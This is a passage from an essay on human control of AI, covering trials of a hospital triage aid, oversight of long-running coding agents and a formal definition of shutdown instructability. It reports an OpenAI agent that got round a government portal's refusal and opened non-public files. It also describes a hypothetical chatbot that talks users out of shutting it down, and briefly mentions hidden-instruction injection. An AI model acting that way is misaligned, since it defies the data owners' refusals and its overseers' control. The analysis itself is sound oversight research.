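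The hospital tests prediction by showing nurses a patient's details and asking what the aid will propose. It uses a set of cases in which the aid is wrong half the time. If the aid were right 95% of the time, as it might be with an ordinary sample of patients, a nurse who knew a lot about medicine and nothing about the aid could score about 95% by always giving the medically correct answer. The same nurse would score 50% on the hospital's set, where the required average is 75%.

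For the main trial, 40 nurses each see 200 simulated patients. The aid's real error rate is 5%, so the testers plant errors in 10 of each nurse's 200 cases and do not say which. A higher rate would give them more data per hour but would also put the nurses on their guard. In total there are 8,000 cases, of which 400 are errors. The nurses have to correct at least 60% of the errors and spoil no more than 2% of the right proposals. By the net-effect formula, nurses who only just met both limits would raise accuracy by

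0.05 × 0.60 − 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.011,

or 1.1 percentage points. With 400 planted errors, the measured share could easily be five points too high or too low by chance, so testers who want to be confident of 60% should look for about 65% in the trial.

The last requirement concerns responsibility. The testers draw 300 decisions from a pilot and trace each one through the records to a named person. They interview that person to find out whether he or she understands the aid's limits and expects to answer for the decision. They also check that the person had the time and authority to intervene, following the rule of Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues on ability, authority and responsibility. All 300 decisions must pass, which would let the testers be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of all decisions would fail.

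Suppose two suppliers offer the hospital different designs of the aid. Each aid alone is right in 95% of cases, and nurses working without an aid are right in 91%.

| Requirement | Limit | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals with 90 seconds for review | At least 95% | 97% | 96% |
| Aid's output predicted correctly | At least 75% | 81% | 79% |
| Planted errors corrected | At least 60% | 70% (280 of 400) | 66% (264 of 400) |
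| Right proposals spoiled | At most 2% | 1% (76 of 7,600) | 5% (380 of 7,600) |
| Decisions traceable to a person who understands the aid and answers for it | All 300 | 180 of 300 | 300 of 300 |
| Accuracy with the nurses | Above 95% | 97.6% | 93.6% |

### When EHC passes and MHC fails

Design A has effective human control. The nurses' corrections take effect, and the nurses and the aid do better together than either would alone. But 120 of the 300 decisions can't be traced to anyone who can answer for them, and all 120 come from night shifts.

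The testers find that at night, when fewer doctors are on duty, the supplier's engineers adjust the aid so that it marks fewer patients as urgent. The engineers understand the adjustment but believe, because of the contract, that only the hospital answers for triage. The hospital's clinical lead expects to answer for triage, but nobody has told her about the adjustment. The nurses don't know about it either, but they still predict the aid's output fairly well because the adjustment changes only a few borderline cases.

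Whether a patient should wait longer because the hospital has fewer doctors at night is a moral as well as a medical question. In Design A, nobody who understood that they would be accountable for the answer had considered it. To fix this, the supplier has to stop adjusting the aid without approval, and the clinical lead needs test results for each setting and the power to refuse it. The nurses need to see which setting is active, and the contract has to state who is accountable for what. A more accurate model or a better display of the patient's vital signs would not help, and accuracy may even fall slightly if the lead rejects an adjustment as wrong.

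Recording each nurse's name more carefully would be the wrong fix, because it would produce 300 names but the night nurses would be taking the blame for a setting they had never heard of. The interviews are meant to reveal this problem.

### When MHC passes and EHC fails

Under Design B, every decision can be traced to someone who understands the aid and expects to answer for it. But the nurses override 380 correct proposals and fix only 264 wrong ones, so accuracy falls to 93.6%. The bail judge's case is similar, but a hospital has less reason to accept lower accuracy in order to have a human decide.

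The designers should begin with the 380 right proposals that nurses spoiled. Suppose that 300 of them concern patients with chronic lung disease, whose blood oxygen is always low. The screen shows the reading in red without indicating that it is normal for the patient, so the nurses mark the patient as urgent. The supplier adds each patient's usual reading to the screen, and the hospital adds such cases to the training. In a second trial, nurses spoil 1.5% of right proposals, or 114, and correct as many errors as before. Accuracy rises to 96.9%, and Design B now meets every requirement.

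Before paying for the repair, the hospital might ask whether the original result was bad enough to need it. Most of the spoiled proposals gave priority to someone who could have waited, whereas the aid's most dangerous errors delay patients who need urgent care. Missing an error may well do more than about 1.4 times as much harm as spoiling a right proposal, and if it does, the nurses were worth having even at 93.6%. But the hospital has to set the ratio before the trial, because afterwards anyone could pick one that makes their preferred design pass.

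### Fixed limits or a weighted balance

The hospital now has to choose between the designs, and it could do so by two different rules. One treats legal and moral requirements as fixed limits, and improves performance as far as the limits allow:

choose the design with the highest accuracy among those that meet every limit.

The other gives each aim a weight and adds the results:

score = a × accuracy + (1 − a) × traceability.

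Suppose the supplier of Design A has mostly repaired it, so that 98% of its decisions are traceable. The repaired Design B is at 100%. Under the fixed limits, the hospital has to choose B. With equal weights, B also scores higher, at 98.4 to 97.8. But if accuracy counts for 80% of the score, A scores higher, at 97.6 to 97.5. For every 8,000 patients, A gives 54 more the right priority than B does, but makes 160 decisions for which nobody can answer.

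A supporter of weighting can say that this trade-off is worthwhile, since one of the 54 may be the woman with sepsis. Fixed limits could also rule out both designs. If the hospital then went back to unaided triage, it would get about 520 more decisions wrong per 8,000 patients than with Design A.

These are serious objections, but weighting has a worse problem. The result depends on the choice of 80%, which has no obvious justification, and on how accuracy and traceability are scaled, since they have no common unit. Weighting also lets a benefit to some patients cancel what the hospital owes to others. If the law entitles a patient to an answer from someone responsible for the decision, the hospital cannot refuse to give it because another patient received a better decision.

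Setting a fixed limit still requires weighing one aim against another. When the hospital chose 90 seconds rather than 120, it accepted slightly hastier reviews so that patients would wait less. But it made this choice once, before it knew which design would benefit, and it can explain the choice in public. It can also set an interim limit while a supplier makes repairs. If a limit turns out to cause many deaths, the people with the authority to set it can change it, just as a legislature could hand bail decisions to a program.

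Most work on MHC fits fixed limits better, though none of it compares the two rules. Tracking and tracing are meant as necessary conditions, as are the four properties of Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, and a high score elsewhere does not make up for a missing necessary condition. HFM-330's draft requirements use "shall", which engineers use to mean that something is compulsory, but this is weaker evidence because the drafts use it for every requirement, not just the legal and moral ones.

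The "dynamic balance" that Flemisch and colleagues describe is between people and AI-based systems, not a rate for trading meaningful human control against effective human control. *Operationalization of meaningful human control for military AI* (2023), from the Dutch applied research organisation TNO, proposes moral models that a machine can interpret. People would prepare these before use for situations such as a mass attack that leaves no time to decide. Such a model could contain absolute prohibitions as easily as weights, so the proposal does not necessarily involve weighting, and TNO describes the approach as still under research.

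The fixed-limits rule applies most clearly to legal requirements. The hospital has more freedom to make trade-offs where the law sets no requirement and the moral question is one of degree, such as whether nurses should have 90 seconds or 100.

### What nobody can yet measure

The triage test quantifies traceability but not MHC itself. After its 2024 symposium on MHC in information warfare, the NATO Science and Technology Organization was still calling for "robust evaluation metrics for MHC". Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) proposed methods for analysis, design and evaluation in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, they described this as a first step towards the detailed standards that the principle needs to be effective. TNO reports in *Meaningful human control in defence applications*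 that it has a laboratory test for measuring the degree of human control.

Testers can use a laboratory score to compare designs, but not to determine how much control a nurse needs to be held fairly responsible. They can interview her to learn what she knew and what she expected to answer for, and someone then has to judge whether that was enough.

Tracking is also hard to test, because the system has to respond to every relevant reason and a tester can only try the ones somebody has thought of. Suppose the triage aid underrates pain that patients describe through an interpreter, and so errs twice as often with them. If they are 2% of patients, overall accuracy falls by only 0.1 percentage points, and Design B would still pass. The hospital can set a separate limit for this group once it suspects a problem, but the figures in the table would not have given it a reason to suspect one.

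The testers also cannot measure the risk of rare disasters, because they would need too many simulated cases. If no patient comes to catastrophic harm in 8,000 cases, they can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1 in 2,700. To show that it is below 1 in 100,000, they would need 300,000 cases without a disaster, which would take nurses 7,500 hours at 90 seconds each. The testers would also have to assume that the simulation includes whatever causes the disasters.

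The nurses also know that they are in a trial, and may concentrate harder than on an ordinary night. Planting errors during real shifts would give a better measure of r, the share of errors that the nurses correct. But before any planted error affected a patient, a second nurse would have to catch it if the first one missed it, and few emergency departments have a nurse to spare.

### Retraining the system

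A trial applies to the system that the nurses used in it. Suppose that the supplier of Design B retrains the aid and halves its error rate, from 5% to 2.5%. The nurses are as good as before, correcting 66% of errors and spoiling 1.5% of right proposals. Their contribution was 1.9 percentage points and is now

0.025 × 0.66 − 0.975 × 0.015 ≈ 0.002,

or about 0.2 points. The old limits no longer guarantee any gain at all, since nurses who only just met them would make the new aid slightly less accurate. So the hospital has to set new limits as well as repeat the trial.

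Retraining can also weaken MHC. The nurses learned where the old version failed, and the new one may fail elsewhere. If the clinical lead has not seen the new test results, she may no longer understand the system she answers for, even though her name is still in every record. The hospital could require her approval for each new version and keep the old one running until she gives it.

Boardman and McNeish call for rapid testing whenever developers refine, retrain or adapt a system. They also want people to reassess human control when the setting changes, because the same system may then need a different kind of control. A flu epidemic, for example, could change the aid's error rate even if the software stayed the same. They acknowledge that this reassessment will be hard to do quickly during a military operation, and leave the method to future work.

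### Joining it to other systems

Two systems that each pass their own test can fail together. Suppose the hospital connects the triage aid to a program that assigns beds and has also passed its acceptance test. As soon as the aid proposes that a patient is urgent, the bed program reserves a bed with a heart monitor. The triage nurse still has 90 seconds to review the proposal, and when she changes it, the patient's priority changes too. But the program may have reserved the last monitored bed two seconds after the proposal appeared, leaving a sicker patient who arrived during her review in a corridor.

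Neither supplier has broken a requirement. The hospital measured the nurse's time up to when the triage decision took effect, but the connection created an earlier effect that she does not see. She still controls the triage aid but no longer controls what happens because of it. The simplest fix is to make the bed program wait until she confirms the proposal. The hospital should also reword the time requirement so that the 90 seconds must pass before the proposal affects any connected system.

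Boardman and McNeish warn that people can lose control of a combination of systems even when they control each one. They recommend a new assessment whenever an organisation connects systems, then monitoring for behaviour that no system shows alone. For teams of several people and machines, *Team Metrics* (2024) identifies a need for distributed measures of teamwork, coordination and readiness, because the team as a whole has to keep adequate control of the autonomous parts.

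Traceability also needs a new test. The clinical lead answers for the triage aid, and a bed manager may answer for the bed program, but neither necessarily understands what the two programs do together. Someone must be able to understand the combination and expect to answer for it. The natural candidate is whoever approved the connection. In many hospitals that may be an IT manager, who would then need clinical advice and the authority to disconnect the programs.

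## Control over AI agents that run for long or in large numbers

The triage nurse can consider each proposal before it takes effect, but someone using an AI agent usually cannot. An agent carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser, without approval for each step. A developer might ask an agent to repair a company's website and hear nothing until it has changed thirty files. This makes both meaningful human control (MHC) and effective human control (EHC) harder to achieve, since most accounts of them start from one operator, one system and a decision the operator can weigh.

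### Many steps and many agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long turns last in Claude Code, the company's programming agent. A turn ends when the agent finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts it. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the longest turns matter more for control. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It then fell somewhat while the number of users doubled. Anthropic also mentions systems of several agents that work by themselves for hours.

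Agents can probably do more alone than their users let them. The evaluation organisation METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing a task that would take a person nearly five hours. The five hours are a measure of how hard the task is, not how long the agent runs. Newer models can manage longer tasks.

Long runs weaken control even if the user stays equally careful throughout. Suppose that one step in 1,000 does harm, and that the user would catch half of the harmful steps. The chance that at least one gets past her in a run of n steps is

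1 − (1 − 0.001 × 0.5)ⁿ = 1 − 0.9995ⁿ.

The formula gives 0.5% for 10 steps and 39% for 1,000. It treats the steps as independent, but an early mistake can lead the agent to make others later.

Running many agents also divides the user's attention. If she runs 20 agents and each works for 45 minutes, she has two and a quarter minutes for each, so she is in much the same position as the bank's reviewer with too many proposals. She also has to remember what she asked each agent to do.

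Boardman and McNeish point out that real-time supervision may be impossible if there are too many systems or they are too complex for a person to follow. Both problems are common with agents. That leaves prior control, which in their view amounts to meaningful human control only if people have allowed for the moral, ethical and legal situations that might arise. The commander of the armoured vehicle could allow for what might happen during half a second of automatic fire, but an agent's user often delegates a task because she cannot say in advance what it will involve.

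### Supervision and teaming

One response is to replace human supervision with human-machine teaming. *Human control of AI systems* (Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo, 2024) compares the two as ways to control systems built on foundation models, which are AI models trained on vast amounts of data and adaptable to many tasks. In traditional supervision, a person plans the task, instructs the machine, monitors it, intervenes if necessary and learns from the result.

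Even before foundation models, supervision had weaknesses besides automation bias. People who seldom intervene lose their skills and their sense of what is going on, so they intervene badly when they have to. The organisation may respond by automating more, which makes the problem worse. A small change in the surroundings can also disrupt a fixed division of tasks. Supervisors also tend to focus on performance and neglect legal and social risks.

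Tsamados and colleagues argue that foundation models add five difficulties:

- They process too much, too fast, for a person to follow.
- They are poor at recognising what they cannot do.
- The same request can produce different results, so a supervisor does not know what abnormal behaviour would look like.
- A display that showed everything relevant would overwhelm the person reading it.
- People feel less in control of such systems, and therefore less responsible for what they do.

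The second difficulty may have eased since 2024. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

Tsamados and colleagues call stepping in when something goes wrong "negative control". They prefer "positive control", in which the person contributes throughout and roles change as the work proceeds. The people and machines in such a team need a shared understanding of the task and of each other's limits, and they have to tell each other about problems and intentions. They must sometimes commit to a course of action, which makes departures from it easier to spot. For example, if an agent has committed to only reading files, an attempt to change one is a warning sign. The team also needs conventions, which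 develop as its members work together. Van Diggelen and colleagues make a related case in their summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. They argue that supervision gives people the dull job of acting as a failsafe, while a system designed as a teammate can adapt how it works with them.

Little research has yet tested whether teams control agents better. Most of the 76 teaming experiments in a review cited by Tsamados and colleagues used laboratory simulations and games. Later meta-analyses by Vaccaro and colleagues give reason for caution, since people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Conventions also take time to develop, and a developer who replaces the model every few months may have to start again. It is hard to see how one person could develop conventions with hundreds of agents.

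Teaming does not solve the problem of responsibility either. Tsamados and colleagues concede that research on teaming is mostly about performance and lacks clear variables for assessing whether a team complies with legal and social requirements. They also say that a machine cannot be morally accountable. If roles change during the work, it is harder to establish which person was in charge of a decision that went wrong. A team could meet the tracing condition only if someone who understands the agents expects to answer for each decision the agents are given.

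### How people supervise agents in practice

By default, Claude Code asks its user to approve each action. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. Anthropic attributes this to people moving from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when needed. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction.

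People who are asked to approve an agent's actions usually do. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* gives an approval rate of 93%. The programmer Simon Willison thinks that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will clearly not produce safe behaviour, because they tire of it. He prefers an automatic mode, in which software decides whether an action may go ahead, but points out that it would still have let the action through in 11% of the cases he discusses. He worries more about outsiders who hide instructions in material that an agent reads. An agent that followed such instructions would be responding to the outsider's reasons instead of its user's.

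Anthropic's data are fairly encouraging on the efficacy reading of EHC. Users can and do stop the agent, and 32% of their interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections. But as with the pharmacist, neither the approval rate nor the interruption rate shows what share of the errors people caught. The data also cannot establish EHC on the performance reading. Among Anthropic's staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025 while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, but better models could explain both changes regardless of what the staff contributed.

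The evidence on MHC is more limited. Anthropic also studied its public API, which other companies use to build on its models. A person was involved in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on the most complex, where the agent's actions are presumably hardest to understand. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. A person can also be involved in an action without understanding it or expecting to be held accountable for it.

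Anthropic's list of common reasons for interrupting an agent includes supplying context or a correction, finding the agent slow or excessive, having had enough help, wanting to take the next step personally, and changing the requirements. These account for 68% of interruptions. They all concern the user's own task, and none is that the action might be illegal or harm somebody else. This fits the complaint of Tsamados and colleagues that a focus on performance crowds out attention to other risks, though such risks may be rare in everyday programming.

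In a sample of nearly a million actions on the API, only 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible, but a few of those could matter more than all the rest.

Anthropic concludes that regulators should ask whether people are in a position to monitor agents and intervene, rather than require them to approve every action. The company sells the agent, so it benefits from fewer restrictions, but the experiments on habitual approval support its advice. The results may not apply to law or medicine, because programmers can test an agent's work before they release it. Anthropic's proposed standard also covers only EHC, since a user in a good position to intervene may still believe that somebody else is responsible.

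### The Australian portal

Nobody intervened when an OpenAI agent caused an incident in June 2026, during training on questions about public spending and health data in Australia. According to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*, the agent requested information from a government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance programme. When the portal blocked the request, the agent found a way around the block and opened files that were not public.

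Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from documents that a minister tabled in parliament. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The breach took place between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, which was late morning on 18 June at OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco.

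OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, up to 54 days later. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September, at least 29 days later. The message went to an address for tip-offs from the public, where staff found it the next afternoon. They confirmed the weakness in the portal on 15 September. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records, and the defence minister, Richard Marles, said the portal held only aggregated statistics.

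The table applies the six conditions to two groups at OpenAI. Several of the entries are inferences from the published accounts.

| Condition | People who planned the training | People responsible for the run while it took place |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom of choice | Yes, over the tasks and safeguards | Probably, if they had known of a reason to stop |
| Ability to affect the system | Yes, by setting limits beforehand | Probably, by stopping the run |
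| Time | Yes | Up to about an hour, but only with an alert |
| Understanding of the situation | Partial, since the agent chose where to look | Apparently none |
| Understanding of the system | Probably, as it was their own agent | Probably |
| Ability to predict its behaviour | Doubtful | Doubtful |

The planners came closest to meeting all six conditions, and their best chance of control was before the run began. During the run, the missing condition was an understanding of the situation. A working stop button would have made no difference, because nobody appears to have known there was anything to stop. Services Australia had the power to close its own portal, but it did not know about the breach either. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, wanted the investigation to examine why government systems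 had failed to detect the breach.

EHC therefore failed on the efficacy reading, since no person's action changed what the agent did once it had started. The harm was apparently small, but this was due more to what the portal contained than to anyone's supervision.

The tracking condition of MHC also failed. The portal's refusal was a reason to stop, but the agent treated it only as an obstacle, much as the car with the wrong priorities detected the ambulance but did not pull over. In the case of the unlawful commander, whether the condition was met depended on whose reasons counted. Here it failed on either party's reasons, because the agent acted against those of the government and those of its developer, OpenAI, which said its models "took actions we did not intend".

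Tracing has a different result for each part of the incident. The breach itself traces to the people who chose to train an agent without the usual safeguards and with access to live government websites, if they were in a position to understand what it might do. They can fairly be held responsible if they had good reason to think that an agent might try another route after a refusal, even if they did not foresee this particular breach. If nobody could have known that an agent might do this, the breach may leave a responsibility gap.

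Responsibility for the delay is easier to trace. By 12 August people at OpenAI knew what had happened, and they had weeks to act. Whoever decided when to notify the government, or failed to make sure that someone notified it, can answer for the time lost after that date. Services Australia can answer for the weakness in its portal and for the day and a half when nobody read the email. Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who can answer for the company in public but may not have been in a position to understand the agent.

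OpenAI found the breach by reviewing what Information Age describes as "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". At one minute each, a billion runs would take a person working 2,000 hours a year more than 8,000 years to read. Software therefore has to select which runs people see, and people will miss any incident it doesn't select. Such a review is oversight in Manheim and Homewood's terms, because it detects and remedies failures afterwards, while control prevents them. OpenAI's review led to the discovery of the portal's weakness, but it could help prevent another breach only if the company uses what it learned to change how it controls its agents.

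### A formal definition of shutdown

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, use mathematics to make the difference between having a stop button and using it well more precise. They study a situation in which an AI system acts, a person may ask it to shut down, and the system then responds. Their example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking, which could talk the user out of leaving or open a new window after the user has asked it to stop.

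They call a system "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions. H = 0 means that the person requests shutdown, and S = 0 means that the system shuts down. U is the value of the outcome to that person, with zero as neutral.

- **Obedience:** P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. If the person requests shutdown, the system and any agents it has created are certain to shut down. The "do" means that this must hold whatever prompted the request, even if such a request would never arise in normal use.
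- **Vigilance:** the person requests shutdown whenever, given what they know, the expected value of U is lower if the system continues than if it stops. The system must make sure that the person is vigilant, for instance by not deceiving them.
- **Caution:** the expected value of U if the system shuts down is at least zero. Without this condition, a system could avoid shutdown by making itself too costly to switch off.

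Together these guarantee that the system does the person no harm on average. Whenever stopping would be better, the person asks and the system stops. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as stopping, and stopping is at least neutral.

However, the guarantee holds only on average. Suppose that out of 100 runs of an agent, 99 are each worth 1 to its user and one does harm worth 50, while stopping a run is worth nothing. A user who cannot tell the runs apart expects all 100 to be worth 99 − 50 = 49 in total, so she counts as vigilant if she never stops any. If the harm were 200, she would expect a loss of 101 and would have to stop them all. With better information, she could stop only the harmful run and gain 99 in either case. Similarly, if training runs of that kind were worthwhile on average, OpenAI's staff could have been vigilant by this definition without knowing about the breach.

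Carey and Everitt compare this with "shutdown alignment", in which a system shuts down whenever it should, whether or not anyone asks. A chatbot could meet this standard even if it manipulated its user into giving the wrong instruction and then did the opposite. The results would be good, but the chatbot would fail the user if she came to care only about being obeyed. They prove that a system avoids this problem if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance, where the problem covers all changes of mind that leave the person's vigilance intact. This gives a formal reason to distrust a sealed system that happens to behave well, such as the flood barrier.

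Their definition mainly captures effective human control on the efficacy reading. Obedience makes the person's decision take effect, and vigilance covers noticing and judging. The definition does not require the person to improve on the machine's results, so someone who requests shutdown every time counts as perfectly vigilant even though they get no work out of the system.

Carey and Everitt's definition captures less of meaningful human control. They note that more controllable AI makes it easier to hold designers and users accountable, but the definition doesn't require anyone to expect to answer for the system. The value U also belongs to the person giving the instructions, who may want something harmful, so they accept that designers must sometimes limit what users can make a system do.

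The definition would be difficult to apply to a long-running agent. It requires constant supervision, and it defines vigilance and caution in terms of what the person truly values. If designers could fully specify those values, they could build a system to pursue them and would have much less need for instructions. Even shutdown is hard to define for a system that runs an electricity network or has passed its work to other agents. Carey and Everitt write that the system would ideally stop influencing the world and return control responsibly to its user. In the Australian case, returning control to OpenAI would have stopped the breach, but the government whose files were at stake would still have had no way to request it.
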